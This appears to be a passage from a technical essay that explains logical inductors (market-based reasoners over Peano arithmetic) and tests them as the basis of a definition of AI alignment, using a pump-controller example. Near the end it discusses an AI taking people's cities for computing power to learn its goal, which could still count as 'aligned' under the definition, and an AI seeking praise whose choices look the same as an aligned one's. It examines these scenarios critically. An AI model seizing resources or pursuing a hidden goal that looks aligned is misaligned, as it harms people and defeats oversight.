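The reasoner works in a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic (PA). On each day n it produces a list of prices, P_n, which gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If P_n(φ) = 0.9, the reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in φ, and anyone can buy or sell shares in φ for 90 cents that day. A program must compute all the prices. Each "day" is one step of the program and may take any amount of computing time.

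Listing the reasoner's credences separates what it has worked out from what it could work out. Most people know at once that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but with fifteen or twenty 1s they have to count. Until someone counts, the longer sentence keeps its listed credence.

Theorems come from a separate program, the deductive process. By day n it has released a finite set of sentences, D_n, which includes everything it released earlier. For example, D_n could be all the theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to assign good probabilities to sentences long before the deductive process proves or disproves them.

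Traders will hold shares in sentences that the deductive process has not yet settled, and the definition uses plausible worlds to value these shares. A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence, assigns true to everything in D_n, and follows the truth tables for "and," "or" and "not." It can contain mathematical errors that D_n has not yet exposed. Before the deductive process settles a digit of π, the digit is 7 in some plausible worlds, 8 in others, and both in still others. Each new theorem rules out some of these worlds.

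A trader is a program that outputs a rule for each day specifying how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to that day. A trader can sell shares it does not own, receiving the price now and owing $1 per share if the sentence is true. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its rule for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices.

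A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, considered on every day and in every world plausible on that day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases "1 + 1 = 2" on day 40, the trader's largest possible loss is the $19.50 it has spent by day 39, when the shares are still worthless in some plausible world. From day 40 on, every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds. The trader is then $20 ahead and gains another 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

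A market P satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process D if no efficiently computable trader exploits P relative to D. A logical inductor is a market that satisfies the criterion.

### Selling three outcomes for $1.20

Suppose a slow program takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. On day n, shares in the sentences "the output for n is 0," "the output for n is 1" and "the output for n is 2" cost $0.50, $0.40 and $0.30. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.20. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader will owe $1.00 and keep $0.20 whatever the output is.

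The profit is not safe right away, because it may take the deductive process a while to show that exactly one of the sentences is true:

| What the deductive process has shown | Worst plausible result | Best plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this output | −$1.80 (all three sentences true) | +$1.20 (none true) |
| At most one sentence is true | +$0.20 | +$1.20 |
| Exactly one sentence is true | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

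A logical inductor can allow a million such trades, since a gain of $200,000 is still limited. But suppose that gaps of at least 20 cents keep turning up for larger and larger n. A trader can sell one set of shares, wait for the deductive process to show that exactly one of the three sentences is true, and then sell the next overpriced set it finds. Because it never has more than one set outstanding, its net worth after k completed trades is at least 0.20k − 1.80 dollars, which is never below −$1.80 and grows without limit. This trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor gaps this large must eventually stop.

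The same argument works for any fixed gap, however small. It also works when the prices add up to less than 1, except that the trader then buys. The sum of the three prices on day n therefore tends to 1 as n grows.

A trader can profit from sentences that PA can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each spends $5. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ," the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

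Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to any relation that can be written as a linear inequality between truth values, as long as a program can list the cases quickly. For example, if A_n implies B_n for every n, then the price of A_n on day n can exceed the price of B_n only by an amount that shrinks to zero. So a logical inductor can't stay noticeably more confident in conjunctions like "sunny and windy" than in their parts. Elga and Rayo's chain argument still applies to each day's prices, which may violate some obvious steps. The criterion excludes only violations that recur often enough for a fast program to keep profiting from them.

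### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that turns any deductive process into a logical inductor. On day n it goes through four steps:

1. Take the first n traders from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. The list pairs each program with each polynomial time limit. If a program has not produced a valid rule when its time runs out, it makes no trades that day.
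2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down a copy's orders if they could lose more than its budget plus its gains so far in some plausible world.
3. Add up the orders of all the copies to get one combined trader. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b), so traders further down the list count for less.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader's orders for the day gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

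It is not obvious that the search in step 4 will succeed, because the prices have to suit orders that themselves depend on the prices. Consider the sentence χ, "the price of χ today is below 0.5." If a trader could buy χ at any price below 0.5 and sell it at any other price, it would have a winning order at every price. A trader's orders must therefore change continuously with the prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

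To price many sentences at once, the proof uses a rule that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy and lowers it by the number the trader would sell, but keeps every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule like this leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys a sentence only if its price is $1 and sells it only if its price is $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

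Suppose that at price p one trader orders 0.8 − p shares of φ and another orders 2(0.5 − p). Their orders total 1.8 − 3p shares, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. If φ turns out to be true, the first trader has more to spend on later sentences and the second has less, so traders that have done well gain influence over later prices.

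The resulting market is a logical inductor because no efficient trader can exploit it. In any world, the combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar over all days. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to make the same trades, and that copy's gains would have no limit even after weighting. All the other copies together can lose at most $2 after weighting, so the combined trader's gains would have no limit either, which contradicts the limit of $1.

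The algorithm does not need to know what any sentence means. It could work from a feed of numbered sentences that reports one day that #92305 or #19666 is true and #8517 is false. The drawback of this generality is that the inductor's updates to its credences are not very transparent, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. The price of a sentence combines the orders of a huge number of arbitrary programs and comes with no reasons that a person could check.

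### Where prices settle

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices, which Garrabrant and colleagues write as P_∞, are coherent, so theorems have a limiting price of 1 and refutable sentences have a limiting price of 0.

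For Garrabrant and colleagues, the main attraction of logical induction is how good its probabilities are before proofs are found. Getting theorems right in the limit is easy. A reasoner could assign every sentence probability 0 and change it to 1 on finding a proof, but its probability for a theorem would be useless until then. Even full coherence in the limit was not new, as Abram Demski had published an algorithm with this property in 2012.

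The limiting prices are also non-dogmatic, which means P_∞(φ) is above 0 unless the axioms refute φ, and below 1 unless they prove it. A trader that starts with $1 could buy one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than its dollar. If the price of φ went to 0, this trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in any plausible world where φ is true. Such a world always exists if the axioms can't refute φ, so the trader would exploit the market.

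The limiting price also has a minimum. If the axioms do not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) is at least C × 2^(−κ(φ)), where C is a positive constant and κ(φ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs φ. Simpler sentences therefore have a higher minimum. This minimum applies only in the limit, so on a particular day a logical inductor may assign a price of 0 or 1 to a sentence that nobody has proved or refuted.

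Non-dogmatism conflicts with Gaifman's condition. If Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true but PA can't prove it, a logical inductor over PA will never approach certainty about it. Garrabrant and colleagues dropped the condition because no computable method can satisfy both it and coherence in the limit.

One can also condition a logical inductor on new assumptions. The conditional price of φ given ψ is P_n(φ and ψ) divided by P_n(ψ), capped at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices can be incoherent, with "φ and ψ" priced higher than ψ. If their prices on day 17 are 0.12 and 0.01, for example, the uncapped ratio is 12. Even so, the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. One could start with a logical inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic and condition it on those of Peano arithmetic (PA).

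If ψ is an empirical statement that the axioms leave open, conditioning on it works like learning from observation. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that some sentences in the market could describe the pixels of a webcam image. The same market can therefore have prices for both the coin toss and the digit of π, which a belief-relative definition of alignment would require. If the axioms refute ψ, however, the conditional prices may not be sensible, which matters when an agent uses a logical inductor to choose actions.

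### Prices before the proof

Suppose a fast program lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all of them theorems. Their proofs may get longer as quickly as you like. For example, φ₁ might take one day to prove, φ₂ ten days and φ₃ a hundred. By the provability induction theorem, P_n(φ_n), the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n, still tends to 1, even if the deductive process won't reach that sentence until much later. If all the sentences are refutable, these probabilities tend to 0.

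Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction to the collaboration between the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proof, and Hardy tried to verify them. After enough had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones that he could not prove.

For the pump AI, φ_n might state that the nth controller in a long series never overflows within some stated number of steps. If a fast program can list the controllers and all of them are safe, a logical inductor will eventually assign these statements probabilities near 1 without running the controllers or finding the proofs. But the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be before this happens. It also doesn't apply to a single sentence on a single day, and the AI in the example has only one program to judge.

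When the true sentences in a list follow no pattern that a fast program can find, a logical inductor eventually assigns each sentence a probability close to the fraction that are true. A list of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them are true in the long run, and if the same holds for every selection that an efficient rule can make, including rules that use the inductor's own probabilities. If the axioms can also prove or refute each sentence, then P_n(φ_n), the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth sentence at step n, tends to p.

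Let φ_n state that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could compute it by day n. If a tenth of these sentences are true and no efficient rule can pick out which, the probability that logical induction assigns to φ_n on day n tends to 0.1. This gives a reason to start at 0.1 rather than 0.6, which Skipper and Bjerring's model lacked. Once the deductive process reaches a digit, the probability of the sentence about it goes to 0 or 1.

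Many lists of sentences are neither all true nor pseudorandom. Garrabrant and colleagues look at the average bias up to day n, which is the average of P_i(φ_i) minus the truth value of φ_i (1 if true, 0 if false). The average can also be weighted, using weights that an efficient rule can compute from the prices. For sentences that the axioms can settle, the average bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, so if it converges, it converges to 0. They call this property recurring unbiasedness.

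It still allows the track record to look badly calibrated most of the time. Suppose that the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that all the sentences in a block are true if some remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. But at the end of a long block of true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, so 0.5 looks far too low. If the next block is false, 0.5 looks far too high by the end of it.

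A stronger result holds when the reasoner gets feedback. If the weights pick out sentences far enough apart that a fast program can determine whether each one is true before the next prediction is due, the average bias converges to 0. An AI gets this kind of feedback when it predicts whether a piece of code will pass a fixed set of tests and sees the result before making its next prediction.

These theorems can be used to distinguish a careful AI from a careless one, which the probability axioms could not. Suppose only 90% of the sentences to which the careless AI assigns probability 0.97 are true. If this continues indefinitely with feedback, a trader can exploit the AI by selling those sentences. However, the theorems only apply to infinite series of predictions, so they don't settle whether a particular 0.97 was reasonable.

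### Trust in later credences

PA can describe computer programs, so it has sentences about the logical inductor's own future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define an expected value for quantities that a program determines, such as the price of φ_n on some later day. They show that, for sentences that a program can list quickly, the difference between today's price and the expected later price tends to zero. In the long run, the market can't keep pricing such sentences at 0.5 while its expected value for their prices tomorrow is 0.95, because a trader could profit by buying today and selling tomorrow.

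The self-trust theorem implies, roughly, that a logical inductor's probability for φ, conditional on its later having a credence above 0.95 in φ, is at least about 0.95, even if its present credence in φ is low. The inductor expects its credences to change for good reasons, although it could be wrong about that.

The exact theorem has to allow for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "tomorrow's price of φ will be below 0.5." If tomorrow's price is 0.5 or higher, φ is false, and the logical inductor should not defer to that price. The theorem therefore uses a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one.

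The market also handles paradoxical sentences about their own current prices. Take, for each n, the sentence "this sentence's price on day n is below 0.8." Its price on day n tends to 0.8 as n grows, and is so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below.

### Does a logical inductor believe that its axioms are consistent?

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. A logical inductor over PA can still become confident that nobody will find a contradiction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to the sentence "there is no proof of a contradiction from PA with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 if PA is consistent. Each of these sentences is then a theorem of PA, because there are only finitely many proofs of that length to check, so provability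 induction applies to the whole sequence. In the same way, the inductor becomes confident that stronger theories, such as the standard axioms of set theory, have no contradiction provable in f(n) or fewer symbols, if those theories are consistent.

As Garrabrant and colleagues admit, this is unimpressive on its own, because a reasoner could get the same result by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. A logical inductor can also learn to distrust inconsistent theories before anyone finds the contradictions. If a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the probability that the inductor assigns to "theory n is inconsistent" on day n tends to 1 as n grows, however long the shortest contradictions are.

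However, the general statement that no PA proof of any length reaches a contradiction has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1, and that price need not be high. The axioms of PA are also true of certain structures with extra, "non-standard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, a non-standard number encodes what looks like a proof of a contradiction. The deductive process never outputs a theorem that rules these structures out, so they always correspond to plausible worlds.

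Similarly, a logical inductor may never become certain that a program runs forever, even if it does. But if a fast program lists programs that never halt, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for every computable f. An engineer could rewrite the pump's controllers to halt on overflow, and this result would then apply to any series of them that never overflow. The pump AI only needs to know whether a controller overflows within the first N steps, so it would not need certainty that the controller never overflows.

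### How long it takes

No program can compute, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute such days. Then, for any sentence φ, we could search in parallel for a proof of φ and for a margin ε with a day after the computed one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search will succeed. If φ is not a theorem, only the second will succeed, because the limiting price of φ is below 1. We could therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA, which no program can do for every sentence.

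No program can compute, in general, how close a price is to its final value. The theorems about prices on day n are more informative, because they apply before the deductive process has settled the sentences. But they also hold only for sufficiently large n, with no useful bound on how large n must be.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes each day's work, but they call its running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. The search in step 4 alone makes the algorithm far too slow to use. Suppose that the combined trader deals in 30 sentences and the algorithm considers only prices in whole cents. There are then 101³⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible price lists, and the algorithm may have to check each one against up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of truth values. The real algorithm needs finer and finer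 prices as the days go by.

A designer could speed up each day by allowing only simpler traders, such as those that run in linear time, but the market would then miss more patterns. Polynomial time is a convenient choice but not a necessary one. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows that the prices of a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders, taken only on certain very widely spaced days, form a logical inductor for exponential-time traders. Part of the difference between a weak logical inductor and a strong one is therefore how much computing counts as one day.

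Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use, and compare them to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which resembles methods that work well in practice. Their algorithm also can't focus its computation on a question that matters, such as Goldbach's conjecture, or weigh whether a digit of π is worth £5 of computer time. They suggest trying a simplified version in a limited domain, with very simple traders and standard approximation methods for finding the prices. In 2016 they wrote that nobody had yet tested how well it would perform.

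The 2016 criterion is still a reference point for work on logical uncertainty. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) presents it as one answer to a problem about programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. With a limit on the length of proofs, FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, and it cannot represent 90% confidence that the other program will cooperate. A logical inductor could give an agent a probability that an unfamiliar program will cooperate, and revise that probability while the search for a proof continues.

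## Can a logical inductor's expectations stand in for the agent's beliefs?

Garrabrant and colleagues expect logical inductors to serve as a "drop-in replacement" for logically omniscient reasoners in formal models, including theoretical ones of artificial reasoners. The belief-relative definition of alignment is such a model. An inductor's prices can fairly easily replace the coherent probabilities in the definition, and the pump AI can then have a credence of 0.9 in φ without breaking any rule. However, the theorems about those prices concern infinite series of predictions, while someone assessing an AI usually wants to know about one choice or a few thousand.

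### Expectations for numbers that nobody has computed

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, but expected utility requires expectations of numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues define these expectations for logically uncertain variables. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that describes exactly one number, and the inductor's axioms must prove that it does. "The output of this program on input 7" is an example if the program provably halts with a number. So is "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, and 0 if it is false." We can write such a formula down without knowing which number it describes.

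In ordinary probability theory, a random variable has different values in different possible worlds, whereas a logically uncertain variable has only one value, which the reasoner may not know yet. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only variables between 0 and 1, but one can rescale any quantity with known bounds to fit.

The obvious way to define an expectation is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, multiply the lower end of each interval by the price of "X is in this interval," and add up the results. But an inductor may take a while to learn that X can't be in two intervals at once. If there are four intervals and each of the four sentences costs $0.90, the total is 0.9 × (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) = 1.35, which is more than X could possibly be. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a different formula:

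E_n(X) = (1/n) Σ P_n("X > i/n"), where i runs from 0 to n − 1.

The formula averages n prices, so the result is always between 0 and 1. It relies on the standard fact that the expected value of a quantity in this range equals the area under the graph of the probability that the quantity exceeds x. The day number n also sets the precision. On day 4 the formula uses the thresholds 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and on day 100 it uses a hundred. Garrabrant and colleagues call this choice "fairly arbitrary."

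The formula rounds X up. If X is 0.6 and the inductor's prices on day 4 are correct, the first three sentences have a price of 1 and the last has a price of 0, so the expectation is 0.75. Whenever the prices are correct, the error is less than 1/n.

In the long run, these expectations have the usual properties of expectations. E_n(X) converges as n grows, and its limit is the average value of X over all the worlds consistent with the axioms, weighted by the limiting prices. For variables that a fast program can list, the expectation of a sum approaches the sum of the expectations. If a variable is 1 when φ_n is true and 0 when it is false, its expectation on day n approaches the price of φ_n.

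### The rewritten definition

For each action a, let U_a be a logically uncertain variable for the utility the principal gets if the agent takes a. On day n, the agent is aligned at a choice if its action maximizes

E_n(U_a).

This replaces the sum over all the ways things might turn out, and it doesn't require coherent credences.

To apply it to the pump, we add 900 to each utility and divide by 1,000. Controller X is then worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false, and Controller Y is worth 0.95. Each of the sentences "U_X > 0," "U_X > 1/n" and so on is true exactly when φ is. If they all cost $0.90, E_n(U_X) is 0.9 and the AI should install Y. If the AI later proves φ, these prices will approach $1 and it should install X. The credence standard gives the same answers.

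The rewritten definition also avoids a paradox described on the Alignment Forum's page about logical uncertainty. Suppose you give a credence of 0.5 to the statement that the googolth digit of π is odd. Either "odd" or "even" is false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that you will win $1 billion. So you seem to have a 0.5 chance of winning $1 billion, which would be worth at least $500 million. A logical inductor doesn't have to reach this conclusion, because until the deductive process refutes the wrong answer, there are plausible worlds in which that answer is true and you win nothing.

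Early prices can still give strange results. On day 4, the inductor may not have worked out that the four sentences about U_X are equivalent:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| U_X > 0 | 0.9 |
| U_X > 1/4 | 0.9 |
| U_X > 1/2 | 0.8 |
| U_X > 3/4 | 0.6 |

The average is 0.8, even if φ itself costs $0.90. The AI should install Y at either number, but the difference matters at other prices. If φ costs $0.97 and the four sentences cost $0.97, $0.97, $0.95 and $0.87, the expectation is 0.94. The AI should then install X if it goes by its credence in φ, but Y if it goes by its expectation of U_X. This is the piano player's problem again, since the value of an option depends on how someone describes it. The discrepancy tends to zero over any series of such variables that a fast program can list, but on day 4 it can be arbitrarily large.

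Following the original formula more closely creates a worse problem. The formula used E[U_H | a], the expected utility conditional on the agent taking action a, so a literal translation would use conditional prices. In Garrabrant and colleagues' day-17 example, the probability of φ given ψ would be 1,200% if it were not capped at 100%.

Now let ψ be "the AI installs X" and φ be "the pump works." The cap removes the absurd number but leaves the AI certain that the pump will work if it installs X. X then ranks above Y only because the inductor has not yet learned how "and" works for these two sentences. If ψ has a price of 0, every price conditional on ψ is 1 by convention, so the AI is certain both that the pump will work and that it will fail.

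Using a separate variable for each action avoids conditional prices. This works for the pump because the text of each program determines what would happen if the AI installed it. In general, someone has to define U_a even for actions the agent will not take, which can be hard.

### Judging a single choice

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. You could set every price in a logical inductor to 0 on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount on any one day, and exploiting a market requires unlimited gains.

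Suppose the pump AI makes its choice on day 23. If we set the price of each sentence "U_X > i/23" to 1, the expectation of U_X is 1 and the aligned choice is X. If we set those prices to 0, the aligned choice is Y. Both markets are logical inductors. So for almost any choice an AI might make on one occasion, some logical inductor has prices that make it the aligned choice. If we know that one option's value is lower than another's, we can rule it out by comparing the two values directly. But if we use the expectation formula for known values too, we can't rule out even that option, because an inductor can misprice "0.95 > 1/2" for a day.

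If we use the AI's actual prices, as a defender of the definition could propose, we get a definite answer, but it depends entirely on the prices the AI had at the time. Requiring them to belong to a logical inductor adds nothing, so an AI that reached a credence of 0.97 in φ by careless thinking still passes. An outsider who has to infer the prices from the AI's behavior is in a worse position, because for any finite number of choices, some logical inductor has prices that would excuse them all, and a real machine makes only finitely many choices.

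The verdict also depends on the day. The price of φ has to converge, but it can rise and fall many times first:

| Day | Latest development | E_n(U_X) | Aligned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The AI has read the program | 0.60 | Y |
| 1,000 | Tests have found no overflow | 0.90 | Y |
| 20,000 | Many similar programs have turned out to be safe | 0.97 | X |
| 300,000 | One similar program has overflowed very late | 0.92 | Y |
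| 5,000,000 | The deductive process has proved φ | 0.99 | X |

A "day" has no fixed length, so two AIs that have run for an hour on identical computers may be on very different days. This is a drawback of using the day that the AI has reached when it must choose, though that seems like the natural day to use.

In the long run, a logical inductor can't foresee which way its expectations will move, just as it can't foresee which way its prices will move. Suppose E_n(U_X) is 0.9 today and is equally likely to be 0.97 or 0.83 tomorrow. Installing Y today has an expected value of 0.95. If the AI waits, it will install X in the first case and Y in the second, for an expected value of 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.96. The difference of 0.01 equals 10 on the principal's original scale, so the AI should wait if a day's delay loses the principal less than that. The rewritten definition gives this result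 if "think for another day" is on the list of actions.

A logical inductor trusts its own later expectations, but that trust doesn't extend to another agent's. Herrmann and colleagues' condition for delegation requires the principal to defer to another agent's expectations. Even if the principal and the AI are both logical inductors, it doesn't follow that either should defer to the other on a given day.

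We could avoid choosing a day by using the limit of the expectations. When the axioms settle a question, this gives the same answer as the truth standard. Since φ is true and provable, every logical inductor's expectation of U_X converges to 1, so X is the aligned choice regardless of what the AI could have known. For questions the axioms leave open, such as whether certain programs ever halt, different inductors can have different limits. The theorems show that the limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1, but not whether it is above or below 0.95.

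### Judging a policy

The theorems are more useful for judging a policy over many similar choices. Suppose the AI chooses controllers for one site after another. Let U_n be 1 if the nth new controller runs for the required number of steps without overflowing, and 0 otherwise. The old controller is always worth 0.95, so the AI's policy is to install the new one whenever E_n(U_n) is above 0.95.

Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about feedback covers expectations as well as prices. Suppose the AI finds out how each new controller performs before it has to judge the next one, and consider the sites where it installs the new controller:

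1. At each of these sites, the expectation was above 0.95, so the average expectation is above 0.95 too.
2. The average difference between the expectations and the true values tends to zero.
3. So in the long run, the new controllers that the AI installs are worth at least 0.95 on average, and the principal does no worse than with the old one.

The same argument shows that the new controllers it turns down would have been worth no more than 0.95 on average. Strictly, the theorem needs weights that rise gradually as the expectation passes 0.95, not a sudden cutoff. The theorem also holds when applied only to every thousandth site, so an AI that is careless only at those sites would eventually fail the test too.

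This guarantee is close to what a principal wants from an assistant who can't check everything, but it depends on feedback. If it takes a year to find out whether a controller overflows, the theorem covers about one choice a year.

Without timely feedback, a sensible policy can have a terrible record. Suppose the controllers come in blocks, each ten times as large as the last, like the sentences about remote digits of π. The controllers in a block share a subroutine, and they all fail if it has a flaw. In the long run 97% of the subroutines are sound, and no efficient rule can predict which. A logical inductor will learn to expect about 0.97 from each controller, so the AI will install them all. But each block is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so at the end of a flawed block, more than 90% of all the controllers installed so far have failed. At the end of a sound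 block, even an AI that never checks anything would have an excellent record. The theorems guarantee only recurring unbiasedness here, which allows these swings.

Judging policies doesn't remove the finite-change objection either. A finite number of disasters doesn't change a long-run average, so an AI could ruin the first thousand sites and still pass. If one of those early choices can't be undone, the principal will not care much about the average.

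One way to get a guarantee for finite records is to require a particular algorithm instead of accepting any logical inductor. In Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, the combined trader's gains are limited to $1 and the other copies' losses to $2. It follows that if trader number k never risks as much as b dollars, it can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the tenth trader never risks as much as $1 and gains 5 cents each time the inductor makes a certain kind of error. The trader can gain at most 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144, so the inductor can make that error at most about 123,000 times.

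The limit is useful only if the right trader is near the top of the list. The construction lists every program, and a program that takes 100 bits to write down could easily be around number 2¹⁰⁰, in which case the limit on its gains is about 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ dollars. A designer could instead make a short list of traders that look for the errors that matter for pumps. This seems to me the most promising repair, but the verdict would depend on which errors the designer thought of, and an AI that reasons in some other way would be judged by the designer's inductor instead of its own beliefs.

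### When nobody can compute what the principal wants

The principal's utility can be hard to compute, not just the facts about the pump. An AI's designers might not know how to write down what people value, but they might be able to describe a process that would work it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

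Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave what was, to his knowledge, the first precise version that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The proposal places a mathematical model of one person's brain in a simulated environment with an unlimited computer. The simulated person can reflect for centuries, create a community of colleagues, and run any program. The proposal defines U as the result of this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to compute.

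The AI is supposed to maximize U without running the simulation. Christiano argues that it can still have "well-founded beliefs about U" in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, his summary of the proposal. People can't run the simulation either, but they can be fairly sure that its result would not favor torture. An AI that reasons as well as people do should reach the same conclusion.

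In 2012 Christiano had no logical inductors to supply these beliefs. We can now treat U as a logically uncertain variable, but only if the axioms prove that it has exactly one value. This could fail because a simulated person with an unlimited computer might start a program that never stops. Christiano suggests in the discussion that a safety net could interrupt programs after, say, a million years, but he ultimately wants to allow arbitrarily long ones. The designers could guarantee a unique value by adding "or 0 if the process never finishes" to U's definition. But if the process never finishes and the axioms can't prove this, the inductor's expectation of U may stay above 0 forever.

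It is also unclear how U depends on the AI's actions. If the simulation produces a utility function, the AI can apply it to the outcome of each action a to get a separate variable U_a. But Christiano says in the discussion that he had in mind a single number, which the AI tries to control. The simulated people could watch a simulation of the AI and choose the number in response to its behavior. U is then a single variable, with the same expectation whichever action we are evaluating. To compare actions, the AI has to condition that expectation on taking each one, which brings back the problem of the 1,200% probability.

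One commenter raises an objection about how U is written down. Christiano's definition finds the brain model by searching for one that fits a set of brain scans. Suppose the designers replace the scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the scans but practically impossible to reverse. The new definition first tries every possible set of scans until one matches the code, and then continues as before. The value of U doesn't change, but an AI with only the code can't learn anything about human values from the definition. Christiano replies that the AI could use people's models of one another, or ask people directly. The commenter doubts that an AI could ask a useful question about torture when nobody knows how to define torture formally.

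For a logical inductor, the two definitions are two formulas for the same number. The inductor's expectations of the two formulas agree in the limit, but for a very long time its expectation of the first might reflect a good deal of knowledge about people while its expectation of the second reflects almost none. The AI could then do something terrible and still count as aligned under the second definition but not the first, even though both describe the same wishes.

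The feedback theorem doesn't help, because the AI never finds out what U is. It could practice on shorter versions of the simulation, predicting what the person would conclude after an hour, then a day, then a month, and checking each answer. A logical inductor would become unbiased on a series like this as long as the answers kept arriving in time. But there is no theorem showing how well its predictions would carry over to the very long simulation that defines U.

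Another commenter worries that the AI might "eat the universe" for the computing power to find out what U is. Under the rewritten definition, this could count as aligned. Suppose the AI is choosing between two plans with an expectation of 0.5 each, and expects that computing U would show one to be worth 0.9 and the other 0.1. Computing U first is then worth 0.9, minus whatever the AI expects to lose by taking people's cities for computing power. If it has not yet worked out that people would object, it may expect to lose only 0.05. Taking the cities is then worth 0.85, so it is the aligned choice at that time. A third participant calls such a system an "eventually-Friendly AI," because it might do a lot of damage before it understood its own goal. Someone else replies that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything.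 That may be true, but it is a guess about the order in which the AI will work things out, and the definition doesn't require that order.

### Beliefs about what is good, and wanting it

Researchers disagree about whether logically uncertain variables can represent desires. Some argue that they can, because an agent can use its expectation of U to choose what to do. Similarly, a program that learns to solve mazes stores estimates of future reward. These are only statistical predictions, but the program uses them to reach the cheese.

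The opposing view is that an inductor's expectations are only predictions. Traders make money when sentences turn out to be true, not when something good happens. Suppose a robot does whatever an inductor expects it to do. Whether the inductor expects the robot to stand up or stay seated, the prediction will be right. No trader can profit by correcting either prediction, so something other than accuracy has to determine whether the robot stands. On this view, editing the inductor's expectations about the robot would be more like changing its habits than changing its desires.

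The two sides agree that the goal comes from outside the inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion doesn't specify which prices to choose when several sets would be stable, and a designer could make that choice serve a goal, but the designer would still be supplying the goal. The same inductor can have expectations about the principal's utility, the AI's approval rating and the number of paperclips in a warehouse, which are all variables of the same kind. The rewritten definition represents the AI's desire by the rule that it maximizes E_n(U_a) rather than one of the other expectations. Two AIs could therefore have identical prices for every sentence, and both might install Controller Y, even though one is trying to serve the principal and the other is trying to be praised.

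## What do other theories of bounded reasoning offer?

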